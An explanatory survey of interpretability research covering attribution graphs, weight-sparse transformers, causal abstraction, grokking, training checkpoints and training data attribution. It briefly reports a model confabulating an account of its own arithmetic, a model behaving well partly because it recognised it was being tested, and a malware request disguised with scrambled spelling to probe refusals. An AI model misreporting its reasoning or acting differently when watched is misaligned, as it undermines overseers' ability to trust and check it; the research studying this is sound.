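| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5 |

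Neither path produces the answer alone, but 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The middle steps work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model can't skip them. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly receives one amount from the first number, another from the second, and a constant. Writing f(a, b) for the total, we get

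f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4).

Suppose the feature's threshold is zero and it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The left side is then positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive, which means the feature also responds to a sum of 4 or 6. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step.

Interventions in the original model mostly supported the two-path explanation. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last digit but left the approximate size mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The 98 is consistent with the model adding 9 to 9, but suppressing the final 9 produced 91 instead of the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest.

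The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that wasn't an addition problem. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, apparently because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998. A description of the feature that covered only explicit addition problems would therefore have been too narrow.

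Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. They had also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. The explanation was partly right, because the model did combine 6 and 9. But the graph showed no carrying, and it included a rough estimate that the model didn't mention. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. This is only one exchange with one model, but it is a clear case of confabulation because the researchers could compare the stated method with the traced one.

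A rhyming couplet gave a less expected result than these two graphs. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme on reaching the last word. Steering these features changed the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

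### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those graphs cover only a small part of the computation. The examples show that certain mechanisms exist, but they are weak evidence of how often models use them.

The most obvious gap comes from treating attention as fixed. The graph shows which information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" and leaves out the induction head that found the name by looking for what had followed "Aunt". Older methods could explain this step. The gap is more serious in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World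 War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features at option B, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kamath and colleagues later made progress on this by scoring pairs of features, one at each end of an attention connection. The resulting explanations were usually still complicated because the model spreads the computation across many heads.

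Error terms are another gap, since the researchers can't interpret them or trace them further back. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost every important node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the researchers couldn't find what had triggered the refusal. This is more likely when a prompt is unlike the transcoder's training text, which makes attacks harder to study.

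The graphs also show only active features, so they leave out any feature whose inactivity may have led the model to its answer. This matters for explaining invented answers, which a later section covers. The features may also be too specific. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them.

The replacement model may also work differently from the original. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of disabling the first feature in the original model, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. The cross-layer design may add to the problem. It shortened the average path on one prompt from 3.7 steps to 2.3,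 which makes a graph easier to read. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a single early step replaced a chain in which features for the city and for Denmark may have reinforced each other. If the original model uses that chain, the simpler graph shows the wrong mechanism.

Other groups can now check such results. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces attribution graphs for popular models with public weights. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, published replications and extensions. Researchers have also applied tracing to more capable models. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it on Claude Opus 4.6 in the case of the rigged arithmetic tool. They checked only one hypothesis about where an answer came from, which is easier than explaining the whole response.

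### Training a model to have simpler circuits

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, object that methods like Anthropic's get readable circuits by hiding complicated computations inside their features. A circuit may then partly reflect the researchers' choice of features. Gao and colleagues instead train a model whose actual weights people can follow.

In an ordinary "dense" transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each neuron affects many others. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. With so few connections per neuron, a model can't easily spread a concept across many parts of the network.

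They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other component fixed at its average value. Each circuit consisted of single neurons and channels (individual entries in the model's vectors), connected by single weights. When a sparse model and a dense model had the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

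One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, and none of them is a placeholder for unexplained computation. In an early layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

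A second circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head treats a high average as a sign that one list is nested inside another. However, the average falls as a list gets longer. A nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, but with 40 tokens the average is 0.05, lower than the 0.1 of a simple list with one opening bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would get long nested lists wrong, and it did, even when the whole model was running. Dense models of similar ability also got them wrong. The prediction is good evidence for the explanation because it concerned inputs outside the set used to find the circuit.

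The researchers studied three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. Even among these, the bracket circuit was much less tidy than the quotation mark circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts omitted from the short description have another 1,217.

Sparsity also makes models much less capable. Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both measures, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will probably never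 match the most capable models, and they consider a readable model at the level of GPT-3, from 2020, a goal for future work.

Tracing a sparse model's computation explains only that model's outputs, but people mostly want explanations of models they already use. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar change raised the probability of a colon instead of a new line, but less steeply. These preliminary results show that a feature found in the sparse model can control the dense one, though the dense model may still compute its answer differently.

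*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models used for comparison. But a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining individual weights is not enough to explain an output.

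### When several explanations fit

Better tools may fill many of these gaps. A harder problem is that two incompatible explanations may both pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search thoroughly.

Their main example computes "exclusive or", or XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build it from simpler steps. One can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true:

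(A or B) and not (A and B).

Or one can check the two acceptable cases separately:

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

The outputs are always the same, but the intermediate steps differ, so it makes sense to ask which method a network uses.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output, and ran each one alone. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logical steps consistent with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations of the network in total.

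They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed those neurons and checked whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so the interventions could not settle which of the two the network used or which neurons carried it out.

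The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final part alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

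The researchers counted a circuit if it could compute XOR after they had removed everything else, which doesn't show that the intact network relies on it. Many of the 85 circuits may be spare routes, like the backup heads in GPT-2. But this is a weakness of the test, and researchers use the same kind of test on large models.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. Researchers could prefer the smallest circuit, but in these experiments that left more than one explanation, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a different algorithm. Researchers could use stricter tests that require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts outside the circuit. They could also accept several explanations if all of them predict and control the behaviour, as physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict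 the same results. Finally, large language models might not have this problem. Méloux and colleagues agree this is possible, but think anyone who believes it should show why the problem would disappear in larger models.

### Causal abstraction and the choice of mapping

The second search relied on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that changing the activations mapped to a variable affects the network in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm. This gives a precise meaning to the claim that a network "implements" an algorithm.

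For example, a network might receive four items and have to output "yes" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches, and "no" otherwise. Suppose only the first two match, so the right output is "no". Researchers replace the activation thought to represent whether the first two match with its value from a run where they don't. The algorithm would now treat both pairs as non-matching, so it predicts "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the predicted output.

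Information may not lie in separate neurons, so researchers first apply a reversible mapping φ to the activation h, replace part of the result, and convert it back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with one part replaced).

Distributed alignment search, the method from the previous section, normally restricts φ to linear mappings such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without the restriction, and under five assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it.

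The assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as all finite texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and every layer must have activations that lead to each possible output. The network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and it must solve the task.

The result holds roughly because φ can act as an enormous lookup table. Every input produces a distinct activation, so the table can identify the input and list the values that the algorithm's variables would have had. When somebody changes one of those values, the table supplies an activation that leads to the output the algorithm would give. Researchers could therefore "find" any algorithm in the network, because every test would succeed even though the table performs the algorithm's computation.

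Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. With a flexible non-linear φ, they reached more than 80% accuracy on the matching task in a network with random weights. For language models, they used the task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2, and tested an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. Non-linear mappings reached 100% accuracy even on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear mappings came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task.

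Allowing only linear mappings, as that difference suggests, assumes that networks store information linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information is stored nonlinearly, and a linear search would miss it. They compare the problem to the older dispute about how powerful a probe should be.

Another reply is that the proof guarantees only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues accept this and describe the mapping in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting. Requiring mappings to work on very different inputs would rule out some lookup tables, but perhaps not all, since the learned mappings in the experiments did well on test examples outside their training data.

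*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that which mappings we permit should depend on what we want from a computational explanation, including what we mean by a representation. It also reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a non-linear representation for a variable of this kind, although some small networks trained for the purpose do. On this view, allowing only linear mappings is a reasonable starting assumption for language models, which later evidence could overturn.

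More recent results suggest that even linear mappings need checks. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some kinds of linear mapping can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Stricter mappings avoided some of these errors but failed on tasks with more complicated representations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't necessarily show where the network represents each variable. To show that, researchers also have to assign each variable its own separate part of the network.

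### Should researchers aim for complete explanations?

In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for what they called pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers start from a practical problem, use whatever method helps, and measure the result, rather than seeking a complete account of the network. The same year, Leo Gao defended the older and more ambitious goal of reverse-engineering networks completely.

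The disagreement is partly about what is achievable. Attribution graphs still leave most prompts without a satisfying explanation, and fully readable models are much less capable than frontier models. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". A pragmatist can point out that cruder methods already give useful answers about large models. For example, steering experiments showed, without a circuit diagram, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised when it was being tested.

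Pragmatists are also less troubled when a network has several valid explanations. If two accounts of the network both predict what an intervention will do, an engineer who wants to make that intervention can use either. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network really uses needs a reason to choose between them. But pragmatists can't ignore the problem entirely, because two accounts that have made the same predictions on every test so far may make different ones for the next input.

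The best argument for the ambitious aim is that detailed explanations can reveal failures nobody has thought to test, as the bracket circuit did. Completeness also matters for ruling things out, since a partial tool that can find a hidden motive still can't give much assurance that a model has none. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their method found no sign of danger in a model, this would be only modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

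Lindsey and colleagues say that when a graph works, a trained reader can usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, though testing it takes longer. Simpler methods, such as probes, take less effort once somebody has a hypothesis, but they don't supply one. For example, the researchers found the rhyme-planning mechanism by looking at the graph after guessing wrong.

Gao and colleagues suggest a narrower project that would serve both aims. Researchers could train a bridged sparse model on a small but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal, and try to understand thoroughly how a frontier model handles them, rather than explain everything it does. So far, their bridges have covered the choice between two types of quotation mark and the choice between a colon and a new line.

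## Watching a behaviour form during training

Researchers usually apply attribution graphs and steering experiments to a fully trained network. If they have checkpoints saved during training, they can apply the same methods to earlier versions of the network to find out when a mechanism appeared and what came before it. They choose a measurement, such as a test score or the attention one head gives to a certain word, repeat it on every checkpoint, and compare the results.

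The training loss alone shows little about how a behaviour forms, because it averages over everything the model is learning. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes how Tyler Chang and colleagues separated some of the stages. They compared small language models at each checkpoint with much simpler programs that predict a word by counting how often it has followed the few words before it. At around step 1,000, the models' predictions were most like those of a program that uses only how common each word is. They then came to resemble the predictions of programs that use one preceding word, then two, three and four. Given "The capital of Australia is", a model at the first stage would predict "the", and it could predict "Canberra" only much later.

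One run may be unusual, so researchers repeat the measurements with other seeds or change the data. In one experiment cited by Biderman and colleagues, the complexity of the sentences in the training data determined whether models learned grammatical rules or surface shortcuts. If researchers suspect that one change during training causes another, they can delay or prevent the first and check whether the second is also late or missing.

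### A network that learned to add

The most complete account of this kind concerns a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, where counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 is 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The model soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't trained on. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed improvement in 2022 and called it grokking.

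Nanda and colleagues first worked out what the finished network does. It treats each number as an angle, as in the Clock algorithm described earlier. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network adds a and b in three steps:

1. It converts the two numbers to cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Its attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
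 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes part of the score as
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

A cosine is highest, at 1, when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. With k = 1, each unit adds about 3.19 degrees, so 100 and 20 become 318.6 and 63.7 degrees. Their sum is 382.3 degrees, which is one full turn plus 22.3 degrees, the angle for 7. The score is therefore highest at c = 7, without a separate step to subtract 113.

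With only one frequency, the right answer would almost tie with its neighbours, scoring 1 while 8 scored 0.998. The network adds the results for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5, because all five cosines are 1. The next number up scores about −2, because four of its five cosines are negative.

Several tests support this explanation. The matrix that turns the MLP's activations into scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's activations made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

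### Three phases of learning

Because the researchers knew the finished algorithm, they could look for traces of it in earlier checkpoints. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the scores and measured how well the network did. For the excluded loss, they removed only those frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. The removal should hardly affect a network that has memorised those pairs, but one that relies on the trigonometric algorithm should get much worse.

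| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Loss on other pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the middle phase, ordinary test results showed no progress for 8,000 epochs, although the network was coming to depend on the new general algorithm even for pairs it had memorised. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorising part of the network was still adding noise to the scores for the other pairs, which hid the algorithm's contribution. Test results improved suddenly when training removed the memorised solution.

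This history also explains why the network changed its method even though memorising already gave the right answers in training. The training procedure included weight decay, which, according to Nanda and colleagues, favours the trigonometric algorithm because it needs smaller weights than memorisation does. The total size of the weights fell during circuit formation and dropped sharply in the cleanup phase. Changing the weight decay gave better evidence than this timing. With less weight decay, grokking took much longer, and without it or another method of discouraging complicated solutions, grokking did not happen. With enough training pairs, there was no delay, and the loss fell on familiar and unfamiliar pairs together.

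The two accounts depend on each other. Studying only the finished network would show how it adds 100 and 20, but not that it had once memorised its training pairs or what made it stop. Someone who had only the accuracy at each checkpoint would conclude that the network learned to add at around epoch 10,000, although most of the algorithm was in place by then. The researchers could measure the algorithm's growth only because they knew which five frequencies to look for.

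The restricted loss tracks the algorithm that the network ended up with, so it could miss another general method that formed and disappeared during training. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when grokking would occur, and their measures apply only to this kind of task.

Later work has extended the result. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the appearance of these frequencies in two-layer networks to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some features a head start. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and the same trigonometric structure in an image generator trained to produce a picture of the answer. Both papers study small networks on a task that has a neat mathematical solution, and most of what a language model learns probably has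 no such solution.

### Neurons left over from early training

Some image classifiers contain neurons that respond mainly to one class of picture, such as dogs. These class-selective neurons seem to explain how the network recognises a dog. Researchers measure the preference with an index,

SI = (m − r) / (m + r),

where m is the neuron's average activation for its favourite class and r is its average for the rest. (In practice they add a tiny number to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero.) A neuron that averages 0.9 for dogs and 0.1 for everything else has an index of 0.8.

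Disabling selective neurons often did little damage, but Leavitt and Morcos (2020) pointed out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that disabling them couldn't show whether networks need them. Other neurons might do the same job, and the network had trained with the disabled neuron present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training, adding a term to the loss that discouraged or encouraged selectivity in every layer except the output layer.

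Discouraging selectivity improved one network's test accuracy by more than 2%. In another, cutting the average selectivity index to about one-twentieth of its usual value lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Encouraging selectivity made every network worse. These results did not explain why networks develop selective neurons at all.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly individual neurons in the image classifier ResNet-50 favoured one class of image over others, after each of 90 training epochs. In the early and middle layers, this selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch and fell over the next few. Disabling the most selective neurons did more harm in those early epochs than later, although disabling random neurons was more harmful throughout.

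The researchers then penalized selectivity starting at different points in training. When the penalty began at epoch 0 and stayed on, the network never reached its normal accuracy. If they switched it off after the first few epochs, the network recovered over more than 20 epochs. When the penalty began at epoch 1 or later, the network did almost as well as without one.

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in these layers are vestigial, like the structures Saphra warned about. They speculate that these neurons began as a crude shortcut. Early in training, all the network's layers represent pictures similarly, so later layers can pass on earlier layers' rough guesses about the class. The experiment doesn't fully rule out that a strong penalty during the first epoch disrupts learning for reasons unrelated to selectivity. Raising selectivity early in training didn't help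 either.

The last group of layers was an exception because its neurons stayed selective and disabling them harmed the network throughout training. Within one network, a "dog neuron" can therefore be part of how the network currently recognises dogs or a leftover from earlier in training, depending on its layer. Ranadive and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to networks trained on language.

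### Induction heads that form and fade

The best-known checkpoint study of language models is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). It identified induction heads by testing which heads help to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. Like the induction heads in GPT-2 small, these rely on another head in an earlier layer.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, since it has more preceding text to use by then. In models with more than one layer, most of the improvement on this measure came during a short period early in training, when there was also a visible bump in the loss. Induction heads formed in the same period.

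Many other things might have changed at the same time, so the researchers altered the models' design in ways that affected whether and when induction heads could form. The improvement in in-context learning shifted to match. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models with MLPs, the evidence that the heads account for most in-context learning was mainly correlational, and the researchers said other causes could explain the correlation.

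Checkpoints can also show which mechanism came first. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained small transformers on an in-context task and tested the direct contribution of first-layer heads to the output. At the end of training, removing this contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. Earlier in training, the same heads had helped reduce the loss, which tests of the finished network alone would not have shown.

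In-context learning can disappear during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave small transformers eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters, then another picture to label. Each character always had the same label in training, so a network could either copy the label from a matching example or memorise it in its weights. To find out which it did, the researchers tested it on sequences where they assigned the labels 0 and 1 to characters at random, so that only a network that used the examples could beat 50% accuracy.

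Accuracy on this test rose and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. The network was gradually replacing copying with memory, although copying was enough to solve every training sequence. An earlier study with the same settings did not show the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy had peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Deeper networks showed the same decline, but a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. The researchers describe the effect as roughly the opposite of grokking, since the network moves from a general method to a more specific one.

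Biderman and colleagues' main test measured the ability, not the induction heads behind it. To connect the two, they cite Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who report that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it in their weights. Finding an induction head in a finished model is therefore weak evidence that the head produces the model's answer on a familiar task, even if the model needed it when first learning that task.

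### Testing what the timing suggests

Angelica Chen and colleagues (2024) noticed that language models suddenly develop attention patterns that reflect the grammatical structure of sentences, and that a jump in grammatical ability follows. According to Biderman and colleagues, Chen's team then manipulated when the attention patterns appeared during training and confirmed that these patterns caused the later improvement. If the two had merely followed the same schedule, changing when the patterns appeared would not necessarily have affected grammatical ability.

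*Start Making Sense(s)*, by Rivière and Trott, shows how much work it takes to establish that one change during training causes another when the two happen at the same time. They studied how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of a word such as "lamb", which is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". At each checkpoint, they compared the model's vectors for the word in two sentences and checked whether the distances matched people's ratings of how related the meanings were.

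Performance rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The smallest model, Pythia-14M, had nearly reached its final level after about 1.4% of its training, while larger ones continued to improve. Around the time of the sharp rise, two attention heads in layer 3 of Pythia-14M began attending from "lamb" to the word before it.

This timing was suggestive, but other abilities also improved then, such as preferring "wooden beam" to "beam wooden". The researchers therefore inserted words between the adjective and the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One head still attended to "friendly", but the other now attended mainly to "of", so this second head seems to attend to the previous word, whatever it is. They also disabled both heads at every checkpoint by setting some of their weights to zero. This began to hurt performance at about step 1,000, and did more damage than disabling two other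 heads in the same layer.

Disabling the first head did more harm early in training, while disabling the second did more harm later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton". Testing only the finished model would have underestimated the first head's role in getting the ability started.

In the comparison across seeds mentioned earlier, the head that attended most strongly to the clue was in layer 3 in about half of the nine runs and in layer 4 in the others, but the improvement came at similar steps in all of them. The training recipe may therefore determine when an ability appears, even when the location of the mechanism varies from run to run. In the larger Pythia-410M, disabling the chosen heads had only about one-thirtieth the effect, perhaps because its many heads have overlapping functions.

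Trott describes how Fehlauer and colleagues compared Pythia models trained with different seeds on the same data in the same order. The models' predictions quickly became similar, then diverged, and later slowly converged again, especially in the larger models. Trott suggests that the models first learn the same simple word statistics and then generalise from them in different ways. If so, two models compared halfway through training might make different predictions where they would later make similar ones.

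### Developmental interpretability

Developmental interpretability is a research programme that tries to develop a general method for studying such histories. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed understanding a finished network by identifying the main transitions in its training, as biologists study an organism by following how its embryo develops. The programme's mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded.

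The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss low. Suppose a network has two weights, and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings whose loss is at most a small number ε form a disc with an area of πε. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight can take any value, and the low-loss settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. In general, the volume of such settings shrinks roughly in proportion to

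ε^λ,

where λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. A lower value means that more of the nearby settings work almost equally well, and the theory treats such a solution as simpler. The *local* learning coefficient is this measure for the region around one particular setting, such as a checkpoint. Researchers estimate it by sampling slightly different weights nearby and checking how much the loss rises.

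The coefficient matters because the theory predicts when an ideal learner will switch between solutions. Such a learner favours the region with the lowest value of approximately

nL + λ ln n,

where n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss in that region. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.08 and a λ of 10. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 135 and 149, so the simple solution wins. With 10,000, they are about 1,046 and 892, and the complicated one wins. The learner jumps from one to the other without passing through a mixture, and the theory calls this a phase transition.

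Real training doesn't work like this ideal learner, because it adjusts one set of weights in small steps. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between the two is unproven. They conjecture that most of the sudden changes researchers observe in training are phase transitions in the theory's sense, since the shape of the loss determines both. In a later review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy called the lack of a proven connection one of the theory's two main gaps. She also doubted that phase transitions should be the central object of study, and thought it more important to explain how networks generalise.

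The programme's founders list other ways it could fail. Few important structures might form in transitions, or transitions might happen too often for anyone to sort them. Each transition might involve most of the network, or the structures might be too isolated from one another to combine into an account of the whole. The addition network gives reason to worry about the first possibility, because its accuracy jumped suddenly but the algorithm behind it had grown gradually for thousands of epochs. Asked about such cases, Daniel Murfet, one of the founders, said that performance lags behind a transition and that the learning coefficient gave an earlier signal in a small test network. He didn't know whether the signal would come early enough to catch a structure as it begins to form.

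### Forecasting and steering a training run

Developmental interpretability uses training history mainly to explain the trained network's structure, though its founders also hope to stop a run when a dangerous ability begins to form. Biderman and colleagues propose a programme that puts prediction first, which can be done without describing any circuit.

Developers can now forecast some benchmark scores as well as the average loss, but specific behaviours are harder to predict. One open problem is predicting which passages of its training data a large model will memorise word for word. Researchers tried to predict this from smaller models and from partly trained versions of the large one. The partly trained versions gave better predictions than the fully trained smaller models, but neither was good enough. A reliable forecast would let developers remove private information from the remaining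 data before the model memorised it.

Designing a model's behaviour in advance is harder still. Suppose developers want an image generator's pictures of each profession to include the same share of women as its workforce. Biderman and colleagues report that training on pictures with that share doesn't produce this result, and that no current training method does. The training data affect the bias, but nobody can yet calculate what data would produce a chosen share.

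Most of this research depends on models with public training checkpoints, such as Pythia, which has 154 per model, and OLMo 2. Computing costs limit how many checkpoints researchers use. Rivière and Trott tested all 154 for the smallest Pythia model but only 20 for the larger ones, with none between steps 10,000 and 25,000, so their results would have missed an attention head that mattered only in that interval. Interventions take more computing, because researchers have to train the model again for each one. Companies rarely release checkpoints of their most capable models, so outsiders can't find out whether abilities form in the same order in those models, or whether a mechanism in the finished model is left over from an earlier stage.

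## Tracing an output to the training data

Checkpoints can show when a model learned to answer "Canberra", but not which training documents it learned this from. Researchers call the search for those documents training data attribution. Suppose a travel guide contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Someone might want to know whether the sentence is in the training data, how models trained without the guide would answer on average, or how much the guide contributed to one particular model's answer.

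Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse the average effect over new training runs with the effect in the run that actually happened. The two can differ because data that comes later in training has more influence on the model. Suppose the guide raises the score of "Canberra" by 0.1 if it comes in the first half of training and by 0.5 if it comes in the second half. Over many runs with reshuffled data, its average effect is 0.3. But if it came in the second half of the run that produced this model, its effect on this model was 0.5.

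### Searching for matching text

The simplest method is to look for the model's words in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has made public. For the largest OLMo model, the tool searches all the training data, which is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

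Reading all of that for every reply would take too long, so the tool uses an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted by the text that begins there, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find a phrase, a program can look at the middle of the list, work out which half would contain the phrase, and repeat with that half. Searching 4.6 trillion positions takes a little over 40 of these steps.

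The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds the longest passages in the reply that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the passages that are least likely to match by chance, which it judges by multiplying the frequencies of their tokens. A reply of 458 tokens keeps 23 passages at most.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and excerpts from the same document.
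5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to rare words.

On 98 conversations with an average reply of 458 tokens, the first three steps, which need the most computing, took 4.46 seconds on average.

In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool found the same words in the training data, and the user could open the document and check its source. In another, a line of arithmetic from OLMo's solution to a competition problem appeared word for word in the data from a later stage of training. A long, unusual match like this is some evidence that the model memorised the passage.

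However, Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the documents as causes of the output. If thousands of documents name Canberra as the capital, the model could have learned the fact without any of the ten the tool displays. It could also have assembled a common phrase from parts it learned separately.

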